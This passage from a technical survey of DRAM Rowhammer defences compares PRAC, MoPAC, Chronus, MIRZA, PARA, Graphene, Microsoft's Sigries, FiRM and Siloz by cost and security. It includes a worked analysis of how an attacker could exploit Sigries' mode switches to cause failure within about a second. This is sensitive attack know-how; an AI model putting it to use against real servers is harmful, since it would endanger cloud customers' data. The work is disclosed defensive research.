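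The controller's rule for closing rows probably matters too. Vittal and colleagues simulated a controller that leaves a row open in case the next request needs it. A request for a different row then has to wait for the whole of PRAC's slower closing step. Taneja and colleagues simulated a controller that closes a row as soon as it is allowed to, unless more requests for that row are waiting, so the bank can update the counter before the next request arrives.

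Measurements on real hardware support this explanation. Kim and colleagues tested several rules for when to close rows on an Intel Xeon server with ordinary memory. Closing rows immediately produced the fewest requests that had to wait for another row to close. For the programs with the most such waits, the processor ran 2.13% faster under this rule than when rows were left open, and 1.84% faster under the server's default rule, which adapts to recent requests. The 10% figure therefore probably overstates the loss on a server that already closes rows adaptively.

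The gap between 8.4% and 6.5% is harder to explain. Both simulated machines had the same amount of cache and closed rows early, but Taneja and Qureshi's cores could work on only 256 instructions at once, compared with 392 in the other study. A core that can work on fewer instructions at once runs out of other work sooner while it waits for memory. The workloads and the exact rules for closing rows also differed, and neither paper separates these effects.

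The four simulation papers all propose lower-overhead alternatives to PRAC, so a high slowdown strengthens their case. Samsung, which makes DRAM, partly funded the study in which Kim and colleagues measured a 1.06% slowdown on desktop machines, and two of its authors work there. These connections don't make the results wrong. Since the desktops had spare cache, 5 to 8% is a reasonable working estimate for a busy server until someone measures PRAC on one.

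### What the counters cost in area and energy

Taneja and colleagues compared the chip area of PRAC's counters with that of the counters in their own design, MIRZA, which keeps one for each block of 1,024 rows. At a threshold of 1,000, PRAC needs a 10-bit count for every row, or about 10,000 bits per block. MIRZA needs 11 bits per block but stores them in SRAM, a faster memory whose cells they assume are 20 times as large as DRAM cells. By this estimate, PRAC's counters take up 45 times the area of MIRZA's.

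That ratio makes the overhead seem larger than it is, because MIRZA's counters are tiny. Canpolat and colleagues describe rows that hold 16,384 bits in each chip, so a 10-bit counter would add only 0.06% to the cells in a row. That figure excludes the circuits that read, increment and write the counts. None of the four teams reports a measurement of how much larger a whole chip with PRAC would be, or how much more it would cost to make.

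Canpolat and colleagues estimate that PRAC raises DRAM energy consumption by 18.4% on average at a threshold of 1,000. They attribute the increase to the longer timings, which slow programs down and so keep the memory powered for longer. Their simulation overstated the slowdown, so it probably overstated the extra energy too. Protective refreshes add almost no energy at this threshold because ordinary programs hardly ever trigger them.

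### Cheaper ways to count

MoPAC, by Vittal and colleagues, updates the counters for only a random sample of activations. At a threshold of 500, each activation has a one-in-eight chance of updating its row's counter, and every update adds eight instead of one. The count is right on average, but by chance it could miss too many of an aggressor row's activations, so MoPAC sends the alert earlier.

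With exact counting, the alert for a threshold of 500 would come at 472 activations. During 472 activations, MoPAC updates the counter 59 times on average. It sends the alert after only 22 updates, when the counter reads

22 × 8 = 176.

The chance that a row receives 472 activations with fewer than 22 updates is about six in a billion. In a double-sided attack, both aggressor rows would have to be undercounted in this way at the same time. The designers chose these numbers to allow about one failure per bank in 10,000 years of continuous attack.

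MoPAC has two versions. In the first, the memory controller randomly chooses when the chip should update a counter, and uses a slow closing command only then. The paper gives this version's average slowdown at a threshold of 500 as 1.5%, 1.7% and 1.8% in different places. This version needs a new command in the standard and changes to both the controller and the chip.

In the second version, the chip chooses the rows itself and puts them in a 16-entry queue. It updates their counters during ordinary refreshes and, when the queue is full, during alerts. This reduces the slowdown to 0.7% and needs no change to the controller's commands. However, the standard would have to allow PRAC with normal timings, and the updates take some time away from ordinary refreshes.

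Chronus, by Canpolat and colleagues, keeps exact counts but, like Panopticon, stores them outside the rows. A small separate block in each bank holds all of that bank's counters, so the chip can update a count while it reads or writes the row. With 8-bit counters, the block takes up about 0.05% of the bank's capacity. The average slowdown at a threshold of 1,000 is below 0.1%.

In Chronus, every time a program opens a row, the chip also opens a row of counters, which raises the energy of the access by 19% and total DRAM energy by 10.3%. The counter rows can suffer Rowhammer too, so they need their own protection. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports that designs that keep the counters in the same rows as the data lose up to 10% in performance, while Chronus can use over 10% more energy.

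Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is to open two rows at once. Chips limit how many rows can open within a short period, because each activation draws a burst of current. Taneja and colleagues argue that opening two rows at a time might require doubling that period, which would slow memory down. Canpolat and colleagues had already argued that the extra power is small, citing an earlier study of real chips in which opening 32 rows at once used 21% less power than an ordinary refresh. This measurement is good evidence that chips can handle the power needed for a second row, but it does not show that a memory maker would approve the higher peak current in every chip it sells.

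PRACtical, another proposal, also changes when the update happens so that the bank can do other work in the meantime. *PVAC* (2026) counts disturbances to each victim row instead of activations of each aggressor. *Loaded Dice* returns to random selection and tries to fix its main weakness, the chance of never selecting the aggressor.

MIRZA uses no per-row counters and selects rows at random only in regions with unusually heavy traffic. At a threshold of 1,000, it needs 196 bytes of SRAM per bank. Its average slowdown is 0.05% at a threshold of 2,000, 0.36% at 1,000 and 1.43% at 500.

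These low figures depend on how the chip assigns rows to regions. Programs tend to use consecutive rows. MIRZA would exempt only about 6% of activations from random selection if the chip put consecutive rows in the same region, but 99% if it spread them across all regions. Memory makers can spread them this way at no extra cost, according to Taneja and colleagues.

MIRZA also needs JEDEC to change the standard, which currently offers Alert Back-Off only together with PRAC. MIRZA would use the alert with normal timings and without the counters. This change looks small compared with adding a counter to every row, but memory makers would have to replace an exact count with a probabilistic guarantee and accept larger slowdowns under attack.

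### What an attacker can do with the pauses

Every alert stops traffic for all programs that share the memory channel. An attacker who cannot flip any bits can therefore still slow down other users by triggering alerts on purpose.

Canpolat and colleagues calculate how much of a bank's time such an attacker could take up. If the chip needs N activations to send an alert and then receives R refresh commands, the share of time lost is

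(R × 350 ns) ÷ (R × 350 ns + N × 52 ns).

They apply this to a threshold of 20, the lowest at which they consider PRAC secure. At that threshold, the chip must send an alert after a single activation and receive four refresh commands for each alert. They report that memory throughput falls by 94%, although the formula gives 96% with these inputs.

This result has little bearing on current memory, whose thresholds are hundreds of times higher. At a threshold of 20, PRAC would be unusable even without an attacker: in the same team's simulations, ordinary programs lost 81% of their performance. With an alert after 975 activations, which suits a threshold of 1,000, the formula gives

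(4 × 350) ÷ (4 × 350 + 975 × 52) ≈ 2.7%.

Taneja and colleagues use a different model and find a worst-case slowdown of 1.05 times at a threshold of 2,000, 1.1 times at 1,000 and 1.2 times at 500. Both calculations suggest that denial of service through PRAC is a minor problem today but would become serious if thresholds fell far. In simulations by Canpolat and colleagues with one of four cores hostile, overall performance fell by 18% at a threshold of 128 and by 87% at a threshold of 20.

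At low thresholds, PRAC loses throughput partly because it sends a fixed number of refresh commands after each alert, whether or not the chip needs them all. Chronus keeps the alert on only until the chip has treated every row over the limit. At a threshold of 20, it can also wait for 16 activations before sending an alert. The calculated loss of throughput then falls from 94% to 32%.

Canpolat and colleagues suggest instead detecting and throttling programs that trigger many protective refreshes. BreakHammer does this by tracing the refreshes to the threads that caused them and limiting those threads' memory traffic. This puts most of the slowdown on the attacker instead of on everyone who shares the channel. It needs extra hardware in the processor, because requests reach the memory chip without identifying the program that sent them. It also has to distinguish an attacker from an ordinary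 program that uses a few rows heavily, which gets harder as thresholds fall.

### Why averages are not enough for real-time systems

A cloud customer may tolerate the occasional pause that an alert causes, but an aircraft or a medical device has to finish certain tasks by a deadline. Engineers plan the schedule around each task's calculated worst-case execution time, and alerts can make that calculation wrong.

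*JENGA* (Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a hostile low-priority task delays a more important one. PRAC's counters keep their values when the processor switches tasks, so the hostile task can leave many counters close to the limit. The alerts then interrupt the more important task when it runs later. Refreshing a row also adds to its count, so one alert can lead to others. In simulations, the attack delayed tasks by up to 200% of their worst-case execution time.

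The setting favoured the attack. The simulated machine had a single core and no data cache, so every data access went to memory. The missing cache is realistic for real-time systems, which often do without caches to make timing easier to predict. The simulation used a Rowhammer threshold of 128, far below that of current chips. The attacker also knew the counter values, and the researchers assumed that it could compensate for the effects of ordinary refreshes.

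The same paper gives designers a way to allow for the delay. The chip has to receive new activations between alerts, so the number of activations in the victim task limits how many pauses it can suffer. In the simulated configuration, each pause lasts at most 365 nanoseconds. A task that activates 10,000 rows could lose at most

10,000 × 365 ns = 3.65 milliseconds

to pauses that the attacker had prepared. A designer who reserves this time can still guarantee the deadline, but must then reserve it on every run, whether or not there is an attack. For such systems, the worst-case slowdown is the everyday cost of the defence.

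Throttling would probably help less here than on a shared server. The hostile task raises the counts before the victim runs, so limiting its traffic afterwards would not lower them.

### Do any machines on sale use PRAC?

Sources disagree about whether PRAC is already in use. Abgrall and colleagues write that recent commercial memory devices have it, but do not name a product. Google says current DDR5 systems do not support it.

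Google's account fits better with how researchers have studied PRAC. In 2025, Kim and colleagues, whose team included two Samsung engineers, tested its timings on ordinary modules that had no counters. Researchers who simulate their own designs also compare them with models of PRAC, not with products. Memory makers have explored the technology in actual chips. Canpolat and colleagues cite a 2023 conference paper on a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip with per-row tracking. But a chip presented at a conference may never go on sale, and a module with counters doesn't protect against Rowhammer unless the processor responds to its alerts.

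There is no firm evidence that any machine on sale runs with PRAC switched on. Taneja and Qureshi still described it as optional for DDR5 in August 2026. Vittal and colleagues expect it to become mandatory in DDR6, the next generation, based on a panel discussion at a 2024 workshop on DRAM security. That would not protect the DDR5 modules already in servers, because nobody can add counters to a finished chip. Some large operators now move memory from retired servers into new ones, and Taneja and Qureshi expect unprotected DDR5 modules to stay in use for more than a decade.

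## Can the memory controller protect memory for less?

Unlike PRAC, a tracker in the memory controller comes with the processor and can protect both old and new modules. In simulations, the best such designs do not slow ordinary programs, and they need less than a kilobyte of storage per bank. Microsoft has put one of them, Sigries, into a processor for its own cloud. By one outside estimate, an informed attacker could defeat Sigries in about a second, but that figure depends on settings that Microsoft has not published.

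### How the controller orders a protective refresh

A defence in the controller relies on the DRFM command to refresh victim rows. When the controller closes a suspect row, it uses a special form of the closing command that makes the chip record the row's address. Later, the controller sends the DRFM command, and the chip refreshes the rows on either side of the recorded one. DRFM and PRAC cannot run together, so defences that use DRFM are alternatives to PRAC.

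The command comes in two sizes. The smaller treats one recorded row in each of eight banks and stalls those banks for 240 nanoseconds. The larger treats one recorded row in each of 32 banks and stalls them all for 280 nanoseconds. Each size stalls its banks for the same time however many of them have a row waiting, so a controller that sends a command for a single row wastes most of the command's capacity.

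### PARA stores nothing and refreshes constantly

The simplest way to choose which rows to refresh is at random. The 2014 paper that made Rowhammer public proposed this method, called PARA. Each time the controller opens a row, it has the neighbouring rows refreshed with a small probability p. It keeps no record of the rows it has opened before.

Taneja and Qureshi set p to 20 divided by the Rowhammer threshold. For a threshold of 3,000, that is one activation in 150. The chance that PARA never selects a particular aggressor row during 3,000 activations is

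(1 − 1/150)^3,000 ≈ e^−20 ≈ 2 in a billion.

In a double-sided attack, selecting either aggressor row refreshes the victim row between them, so the attack can succeed only if neither is selected. The chance of that is about e^−40, or 4 in a billion billion.

An attacker can try many times, though. A bank that activates rows without pause for 10,000 years performs about 7 × 10^18 activations. PARA interrupts the attack once in every 150 of them, so the attacker starts over about 4.6 × 10^16 times. Multiplying that by the chance of success gives about 0.2 expected failures, which is within the designers' target of at most one failure per bank in 10,000 years. They chose that target because natural faults break banks at a similar rate.

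The protective refreshes take up memory time. At 46 nanoseconds each, 150 activations last 6,900 nanoseconds. If a bank stalls once in that period, it loses

240 ÷ 6,900 ≈ 3.5% of its bandwidth.

But each command stalls eight banks. If all eight are busy and the controller sends a separate command for each selected row, every bank stalls eight times in that period and loses 27.8% of its time.

DREAM, an earlier method by Taneja and Qureshi, avoids most of this waste by delaying the DRFM command. The chip records the selected row, but the controller doesn't send the command until the same bank needs to record another row. By then, the other seven banks have usually recorded rows too, and one command refreshes the victims of them all. The victims are refreshed slightly later, and the loss falls to about 3.5%. *MORDOR* (2026) also aims to reduce the overhead of protective refreshes, by scheduling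 them more flexibly.

Those percentages describe a bank under constant load. In Taneja and Qureshi's simulation of 22 ordinary workloads, PARA with DREAM caused an average slowdown of 4.4%, about half the 8.4% they found for PRAC. No row in those workloads came near the threshold, so all the refreshes were unnecessary.

### Graphene refreshes rarely but searches a large table

Graphene, a design from 2020, counts activations so it can refresh only when a row is in danger. It uses the Misra-Gries algorithm, which finds the most frequent items in a long stream with a short table. In their survey, Kim and colleagues note that network engineers use algorithms of this family to find the addresses that send the most traffic.

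Each entry in the table holds a row's address and a count. A separate spill counter covers all the rows that are not in the table. When the controller activates a row, the tracker does one of two things:

- If the row is in the table, the tracker adds one to its count.
- If it is not, the tracker adds one to the spill counter. If the spill counter is now higher than the lowest count in the table, the new row replaces that entry and takes the spill counter's value as its count.

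Suppose a table with room for two rows holds row A with a count of 5 and row B with a count of 2, and the spill counter is at 1. Activating row C raises the spill counter to 2, which is not higher than B's count, so the table stays the same. Activating row D then raises the spill counter to 3, so D replaces B with a count of 3, even though the controller may have activated D only once. A count can be too high but never too low, so the tracker cannot miss an aggressor.

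The tracker clears its table once per refresh window. An attacker could activate a row almost up to the limit just before the table is cleared and do the same just after. To allow for this, Graphene acts at half the threshold, or 1,500 activations when the threshold is 3,000. A bank has room for about 620,000 activations in a window, so the number of rows that can reach 1,500 is at most

620,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 413.

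Taneja and Qureshi's exact figure is 416 entries. Each takes 30 bits: 17 for the row's address, 11 for the count and two for status. That makes 1,560 bytes per bank. A server processor with 12 memory channels and 64 banks per channel has 768 banks, so it would need about 1.2 megabytes.

Both methods get more expensive as the threshold falls:

| Threshold | PARA selects one activation in | Bandwidth lost with shared stalls | Bandwidth lost with separate stalls | Graphene entries per bank | Graphene storage per bank |
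|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 200 | 2.6% | 20.9% | 312 | 1,170 bytes |
| 3,000 | 150 | 3.5% | 27.8% | 416 | 1,560 bytes |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5.2% | 41.7% | 623 | 2,258 bytes |

Searching Graphene's entries is a bigger obstacle than storing them. The processor that contains Sigries has 192 megabytes of shared cache, so 1.2 megabytes would add less than 1% to its on-chip memory. But Graphene must search all 416 entries within nanoseconds at every activation. This takes content-addressable memory (CAM), which compares all of its entries at once and uses far more area and power per bit than ordinary on-chip memory. Taneja and Qureshi consider this the main reason that no company has adopted full Misra-Gries tracking.

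### What Microsoft required of a defence

In 2021, Loughlin and colleagues called on cloud providers and processor makers to supplement the Rowhammer defences in memory chips with their own, and proposed new memory controller functions for this purpose. Two of the group, Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman, later helped build Sigries at Microsoft. The programme of ISCA (2026), a leading computer architecture conference, lists their paper on Sigries, *From Lab to Fleet*.

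Taneja and Qureshi describe Sigries as the first Rowhammer defence in production whose designers have explained it in detail in a research paper. They report six requirements from it for a controller-based defence that a company could deploy:

1. It adds very little delay and uses very little bandwidth when nobody is attacking.
2. No individual program slows down far more than the others.
3. Memory keeps responding during an attack, without pauses on the scale of microseconds.
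4. The hardware is cheap.
5. Operators can adapt it to different memory by changing its settings.
6. Operators can choose how much exposure to attack they accept.

PARA fails the first requirement because of its 4.4% slowdown, and Graphene fails the fourth because it needs a large CAM. The second requirement matters more to a cloud provider than to most academic designers, who usually report averages, because an average slowdown of 1% doesn't help a customer whose database slows by 20%. Under the sixth requirement, designers budget for leftover risk, and the main criticism of Sigries is about how its designers measured that budget.

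Microsoft was also unusually well placed to adopt such a defence. Sigries is part of Azure Cobalt 200, a processor that Microsoft designed for its own data centres. Bilgin and Stemen (2025) reported in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that the first production servers were running in November 2025, with wider availability planned for 2026. They say that Microsoft built a custom memory controller for the chip, and they mention memory encryption as a benefit but do not mention Rowhammer. Microsoft designs the controller and runs the servers, so it pays for the tracker but also gets the protection and avoids the slowdown. A processor maker that sells to others would have to persuade its customers to pay for the extra hardware.

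### How Sigries combines counting with random selection

Sigries divides each bank into several sub-banks and gives each a Misra-Gries tracker with a few dozen entries. In normal operation, which Taneja and Qureshi call lite mode, the tracker acts only on rows that reach its activation limit. Ordinary programs rarely activate a row that often. Taneja and Qureshi report that the busiest row in Microsoft's study had 583 activations.

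An attacker can overwhelm a small tracker by using more rows than it has entries. The spill counter shows when this happens. Once the counter reaches the tracker's limit, Sigries switches that sub-bank to heavy mode, which is PARA. The sub-bank stays in heavy mode for a minimum number of refresh windows, and longer if a second set of counters shows that the attack is continuing.

Microsoft has not disclosed the size of the trackers, their limits or the selection probability, so Taneja and Qureshi inferred values for a threshold of 3,000. They assumed 32 entries per sub-bank, in line with the description, and found that with eight sub-banks per bank, none of their 22 workloads triggered heavy mode. This version has 256 entries and uses 864 bytes per bank, compared with Graphene's 416 entries and 1,560 bytes. More importantly, each activation requires a search of only 32 entries. Dividing the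 bank into 16 sub-banks of 32 entries would require 512 entries, more than Graphene uses.

The inferred version did not slow any of the simulated workloads. When an attacker forced every bank into heavy mode, other programs slowed by 4.3% on average and 7.7% at worst. *From Lab to Fleet* reports a larger slowdown under attack because its design sends a separate DRFM command for each selected row. If the deployed chips also do this, sharing stalls through DREAM could reduce how much an attacker can slow other customers' programs.

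### Why switching modes creates a weakness

Kim and colleagues warn in their survey that combining trackers with random sampling has historically offered only empirical security, which attackers often broke later. Each part may be sound on its own, but a proof for one usually assumes that the other has not already let some activations through.

Sigries' designers recognised this problem in the switch from lite to heavy mode. A row can receive nearly 1,500 activations before the tracker overflows. PARA then has at most 1,500 more in which to select it, although its probability of 1 in 150 is meant for 3,000 activations. The designers accepted this weakness for one refresh window and made it rare by keeping the sub-bank in heavy mode long afterwards. If heavy mode lasts at least 8,760 windows, or just under five minutes, a sub-bank is exposed for at most one window in 8,760, which is equivalent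 to one hour in a year of 8,760 hours.

Taneja and Qureshi show that the switch back to lite mode can be unsafe, although it was previously considered always safe. PARA's design permits it to leave a row unselected for 2,500 activations. The tracker then starts from zero and allows another 1,500, for a total of 4,000. A double-sided attack that exploits this switch has only about a 2 in a billion chance of success per attempt, but that is almost 500 million times the chance in steady heavy mode, and it doubles the exposed time to two hours a year.

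The estimate of one second comes mainly from the other switch, the one the designers knew about. They limited the exposure of each sub-bank, but a processor has thousands of them. Cobalt 200 has 768 banks and, on the inferred design, 6,144 sub-banks. An attacker who moves from one to the next can ensure that some sub-bank is exposed in

6,144 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 70% of refresh windows.

What happens in an exposed window depends on when the tracker was last cleared. If it has not lost any of the aggressor's activations, PARA still has 1,500 in which to act and will almost certainly succeed. If clearing has erased nearly 1,500, PARA may have fewer than 150 left, and the victim row has a 37% chance of going unprotected. Averaged over all the possible times, the chance is 4.2% per exposed window. The attacker therefore needs about 24 exposed windows, and the expected time to failure is

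24 ÷ 0.7 × 32 ms ≈ 1.1 seconds.

PARA on its own would last about 13 years on the same processor (10,000 years per bank divided by 768 banks). That comparison even favours Sigries, because the PARA figure assumes an attack on every bank at full speed, while the attack on Sigries needs less than 0.03% of the activations that the memory could perform.

### How much weight the one-second estimate can bear

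Taneja and Qureshi worked from a published description and estimated settings, and did not attack any deployed system. They count a failure whenever a row receives more than 3,000 activations without a protective refresh, even if no bit flips. Measured thresholds for recent DDR5 memory start at about 5,000 activations, so many of these failures would do no damage. An attacker would also have to get past the TRR inside the memory chips. A server with a flawed Sigries is therefore no worse off than the many servers whose processors have no Rowhammer defence.

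The tracker's limit affects the result far more than the length of heavy mode does. If heavy mode lasted ten times as long, the time to failure would rise to only about ten seconds. Taneja and Qureshi assumed a limit of 1,500, the highest value that is safe when the tracker works alone. If Microsoft had chosen 750 instead, clearing the tracker could hide at most 750 activations and overflowing it another 750, which would always leave PARA at least 1,500 in which to act. With everything else unchanged, the average chance of failure per exposed window would fall from 4.2% to about 2 in ten billion, and the expected time to failure would rise from one second to about seven years.

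A limit of 750 would be plausible, since the busiest row in Microsoft's study had 583 activations. That limit might put some sub-banks into heavy mode unnecessarily, or require more entries to prevent this. The analysis therefore shows that a design like Sigries can be dangerously weak if its designers set the limits for each mode separately, but it does not establish how long the servers in Microsoft's data centres would resist an attack.

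Microsoft could settle this by publishing the settings, but it appears not to have replied publicly. Taneja and Qureshi told Sigries' designers about the unsafe switch on 8 July 2026 and sent them a draft of the paper on 3 August. After incorporating the designers' feedback on how the paper describes Sigries, they revised their analysis of attacks across many sub-banks and now report a shorter time to failure than in the draft.

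Keeping the settings secret is unlikely to protect the servers for long. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to defeat seven under-resourced Rowhammer defences. The agents had to cause bit flips, trigger as many DRFM commands as possible, or stall the memory controller for as long as possible. They succeeded no matter how much the researchers withheld about the design. The researchers conclude that secrecy should not count as a layer of defence. Two of them also designed Sigries, whose undisclosed settings are hard to reconcile with this advice.

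### How FiRM divides the activation budget

Taneja and Qureshi propose a replacement called FiRM (filtered Rowhammer mitigation), in which all modes share one threshold. If one mode may let 2,500 activations through, the next has to act within the remaining 500.

FiRM also simplifies the tracker. In Sigries, the small trackers identify which rows are busy, but random selection takes over in a serious attack and does not use that information. FiRM's first stage, the filter, only has to detect unusually heavy traffic in a region of the bank. It divides each bank into 256 regions of 512 rows and keeps one counter for each. Each activation adds one to its region's counter, without any search. A region's total can never be lower than the count for any single row in it, so the filter may raise a false alarm but cannot miss an aggressor.

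The first version, FiRM-P, switches a region to random selection when its counter passes 1,250. Because FiRM-P clears the counters once per refresh window, an attacker may get that allowance twice, once before the clearing and once after. That uses up 2,500 of the 3,000 activations. FiRM-P then adjusts the selection probability to whatever remains, using the same rule as PARA, 20 divided by the number of activations in which it must act:

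| Phase | Length | Must act within | Probability needed | Probability used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | rest of the current window | 500 activations | 1/25 | 1/25 |
| Bridge | 1 window | 1,750 activations | about 1/87 | 1/25 |
| Steady state | 794 windows | 3,000 activations | 1/150 | 1/150 |
| Exit | 1 window | 1,250 activations | about 1/62 | 1/60 |

The bridge is necessary because a region can pass 1,250 activations at the end of a window, and an aggressor would then start the next window with 1,250 activations. If selection dropped to 1 in 150 immediately, the chance of missing that aggressor would be several thousand times the target. The exit phase limits the activations a row can carry back into the normal mode, which removes the weakness that Taneja and Qureshi found in Sigries.

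FiRM-P selects rows six times as often as Sigries during the entry and bridge phases, but those phases are short, so it performs only about 1% more protective refreshes overall if the steady state lasts 1,000 windows. The length of FiRM-P's steady state affects only performance, while the length of heavy mode in Sigries also determines security.

Each counter has 11 bits, so FiRM-P needs 352 bytes per bank, about 40% of the storage of the inferred Sigries. Tracking the phases takes no extra storage, because a counter that has passed 1,250 can use its remaining values to count windows.

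### Protection without random numbers

The probabilities above apply only if an attacker cannot predict the output of the random number generator used for selection. The second version, FiRM-D, avoids this risk by treating rows in a fixed order, but an attacker can use it to slow other programs much more.

In FiRM-D, one counter covers 16 rows from each of 32 banks. The larger DRFM command can treat one row per bank at a time, so 16 commands cover the whole group, and a small pointer records which row comes next. Taneja and Qureshi allow 411 nanoseconds for each step, longer than the 280 nanoseconds the command itself takes, presumably because the controller first has to make every bank record a row.

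The timing of the 16 commands determines who bears the cost. A controller could wait until the counter reaches 1,500 and send them all together. Ordinary programs would lose nothing, but the memory would stop for 6.6 microseconds at a time during an attack, which breaks the third of Microsoft's requirements. Alternatively, the controller could spread the commands evenly. A row may have to wait for 17 steps, including one that clearing the counter can delay, so the controller would send a command every

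3,000 ÷ 17 ≈ 176 activations.

This avoids long pauses, but it slowed ordinary programs by an average of 38% in simulation, and by up to 60%.

FiRM-D does nothing until the counter reaches 1,250 and then sends the commands at a steady pace. It has only 500 activations left, so it must send one every

500 ÷ 17 ≈ 29 activations.

A row can then receive at most 2,500 + 17 × 29 = 2,993 activations before its neighbours are protected. This limit is guaranteed rather than probabilistic, and enforcing it takes 544 bytes per bank. Ordinary programs in the simulation never reached 1,250, so they did not slow down. During an attack, other programs ran about half as fast, because every command stalls all 32 banks and the controller has to treat the whole group to protect one row.

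The table compares the designs at a threshold of 3,000. The totals are for a processor with 768 banks, and the slowdowns come from Taneja and Qureshi's simulations.

| Design | Entries searched per activation | Storage per bank | Total storage | Average benign slowdown | Average slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA with DREAM | none | none | none | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Graphene | 416 | 1,560 bytes | 1.20 MB | almost none | not reported |
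| Sigries, as inferred | 32 | 864 bytes | 0.66 MB | 0% | 4.3% |
| FiRM-P | none | 352 bytes | 0.27 MB | 0% | 4.3% |
| FiRM-D | none | 544 bytes | 0.42 MB | 0% | 2 times |

Taneja and Qureshi defend FiRM-D's slowdown by arguing, as was argued for MIRZA, that a hostile program can already cause similar delays. They add that the slowdown ends when the attack does. Their other design may suit a shared cloud server, where keeping other customers at nearly full speed could justify a failure once in many years of continuous attack. FiRM-D makes more sense where a single corrupted bit would be worse than a temporary halving of speed.

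### Does a precise tracker still earn its cost?

A precise tracker has one measurable advantage over FiRM's plain counters. If a program activates ten rows in one region very heavily, Sigries can track each row and act once per 1,500 activations. FiRM-P does not measure how many rows are involved, so it selects one activation in 150. Other programs would slow by 0.4% under Sigries and by 4.3% under FiRM-P.

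Taneja and Qureshi consider this advantage irrelevant because an attacker who understands Sigries can cause the larger slowdown by using a few more rows, and one who sticks to ten rows achieves nothing. In their simulation, ordinary programs never triggered either defence. On average, a region received 474 activations per window, far below the limit of 1,250.

That argument is convincing about attackers but less so about ordinary programs. The 22 simulated workloads come from standard benchmark collections, and Bilgin and Stemen say that such benchmarks did not match what Microsoft observed in its cloud. Microsoft built more than 140 of its own benchmark variants to design Cobalt 200. The busiest row in the simulation had 312 activations, compared with 583 in Microsoft's study. A few rows that busy in one region would push FiRM's counter past 1,250, although none would be close to causing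 a bit flip. The program would then trigger protective refreshes that a precise tracker would have avoided.

The average slowdown would probably be small. When Taneja and Qureshi lowered the filter's limit to 750 for a threshold of 2,000, some ordinary programs triggered it, but the average slowdown was only 0.5%. Microsoft's second requirement concerns the worst-affected program, though, and 22 benchmarks are too few to rule out large slowdowns in other programs that cloud customers run. Testing FiRM's counters on Microsoft's own workloads would show whether the precise tracker is worth its additional 512 bytes per bank and its 32-entry search.

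## What do software defences cost?

Software defences can protect machines that people already own, whereas a defence in the memory controller requires a new processor. Operators can also update software when researchers find a new attack or measure a lower threshold. But software cannot observe which rows the controller activates or how the chip arranges them, and it cannot directly refresh a particular row. As Loughlin and colleagues explained in 2021, software has to remove some of the row's data from the processor's cache and read it again, and even then the controller may not open the row.

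Siloz, SoftTRR and Memory Band-Aid work around these gaps. Siloz keeps cloud customers in separate parts of memory, so that one customer cannot hammer another's data. SoftTRR refreshes the rows that hold a computer's page tables, and Memory Band-Aid limits how fast a program can use memory. Siloz and SoftTRR slow ordinary programs by less than 1% on average but leave a lot unprotected. Memory Band-Aid protects more, but on current AMD processors it makes programs take about five times as long.

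### Guard rows and the memory they waste

The simplest way to isolate data is to leave empty guard rows between different owners. A hostile program can then flip bits only in its own rows and in the guard rows. If each owner has n consecutive rows followed by g guard rows, the share of memory lost is

g ÷ (n + g).

If every row of data needs protection from the next, one guard row between each pair wastes 50% of memory, two waste 67% and four waste 80%. ZebRAM, a 2018 design, used one guard row for each row of data. Modern server memory needs four, according to *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023), because hammering now affects rows further away. ZebRAM can recover some of the lost memory by using its guard rows as swap space, which holds data that programs are not using. ZebRAM slows programs by 4 to 5%, according to *SoftTRR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

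Guard rows take up little memory when they protect large blocks. An owner with 1,024 consecutive rows loses only 0.4% of its memory to four guard rows. But much of the data that needs protection comes in small pieces. The main example is page tables, in which the operating system records which memory each program may use. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) points out that isolating every page of these tables would take tens of thousands of separate regions of a few kilobytes each.

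Memory controllers make isolation harder by spreading consecutive data across all banks. This lets a program use many banks at once, but pages that belong to different owners can end up next to each other in every bank. An operator could turn this interleaving off and give each owner its own banks, but Loughlin and colleagues cite measurements in which using banks in parallel cut the running time of some programs by more than 18%.

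### How Siloz separates virtual machines

Siloz, a modified version of the Linux hypervisor KVM, isolates large blocks without giving up interleaving. A hypervisor runs virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Siloz relies on the division of each bank into many subarrays, which are blocks of 512 to 2,048 rows with amplifiers between them. Hammering a row disturbs nearby rows in the same subarray but not rows in other subarrays.

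A virtual machine confined to one subarray would have only one bank to work with. Siloz therefore forms groups that contain one subarray from every bank. The test server had two Intel Xeon Gold 6230 processors, each with 192 gibibytes (GiB) of DDR4 memory. On that server, a group holds

192 banks × 1,024 rows × 8 KiB = 1.5 GiB.

Siloz gives each virtual machine whole groups. It presents these groups to Linux as separate pools of memory, like those Linux already manages on servers with several processors, so Siloz can reuse Linux's existing memory allocation code.

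The hypervisor's extended page tables need extra protection because they determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. A customer who flipped a bit in them might escape from the assigned groups. Newer processors can check these tables for tampering. On older ones, Siloz puts the tables in a single row of each bank and reserves a block of 32 rows around it, mostly as guard rows. This takes up 0.024% of memory.

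The researchers tested isolation by running an extended version of Blacksmith, the automated attack program, inside one group. Bits flipped inside the group on all six memory modules they examined, and none flipped outside it. In a separate test, the guard rows kept the protected rows free of flips.

With Siloz, performance stayed within 0.5% of unmodified KVM, on average, across databases, a sorting job and standard processor benchmarks. The differences were smaller than the noise in individual tests. This is plausible because Siloz places a virtual machine's memory when the machine starts and does almost nothing afterwards. It also never reacts to hammering, so an attacker cannot trigger protective refreshes that slow other customers down.

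### What Siloz wastes and what it leaves exposed

The main drawback of Siloz is that it wastes memory by rounding each virtual machine's allocation up to whole groups. The 160 GiB virtual machine used in the test needs 107 groups and wastes 0.3% of their memory. A machine with 4 GiB needs three groups and wastes 11%, and one with 512 mebibytes (MiB) wastes two-thirds of its only group. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits* reports that subarray-sized blocks left 33% of memory stranded in its evaluations. It proposes a two-level allocator that puts small requests in a region with guard rows.

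Groups also limit how many customers can share a server. Each processor in the test server has 128 groups, and the hypervisor needs at least one. DDR5 servers can have more banks, which would make the groups larger. Loughlin and colleagues note that several large cloud providers already sell virtual machines in steps of about one group, so they may waste little memory.

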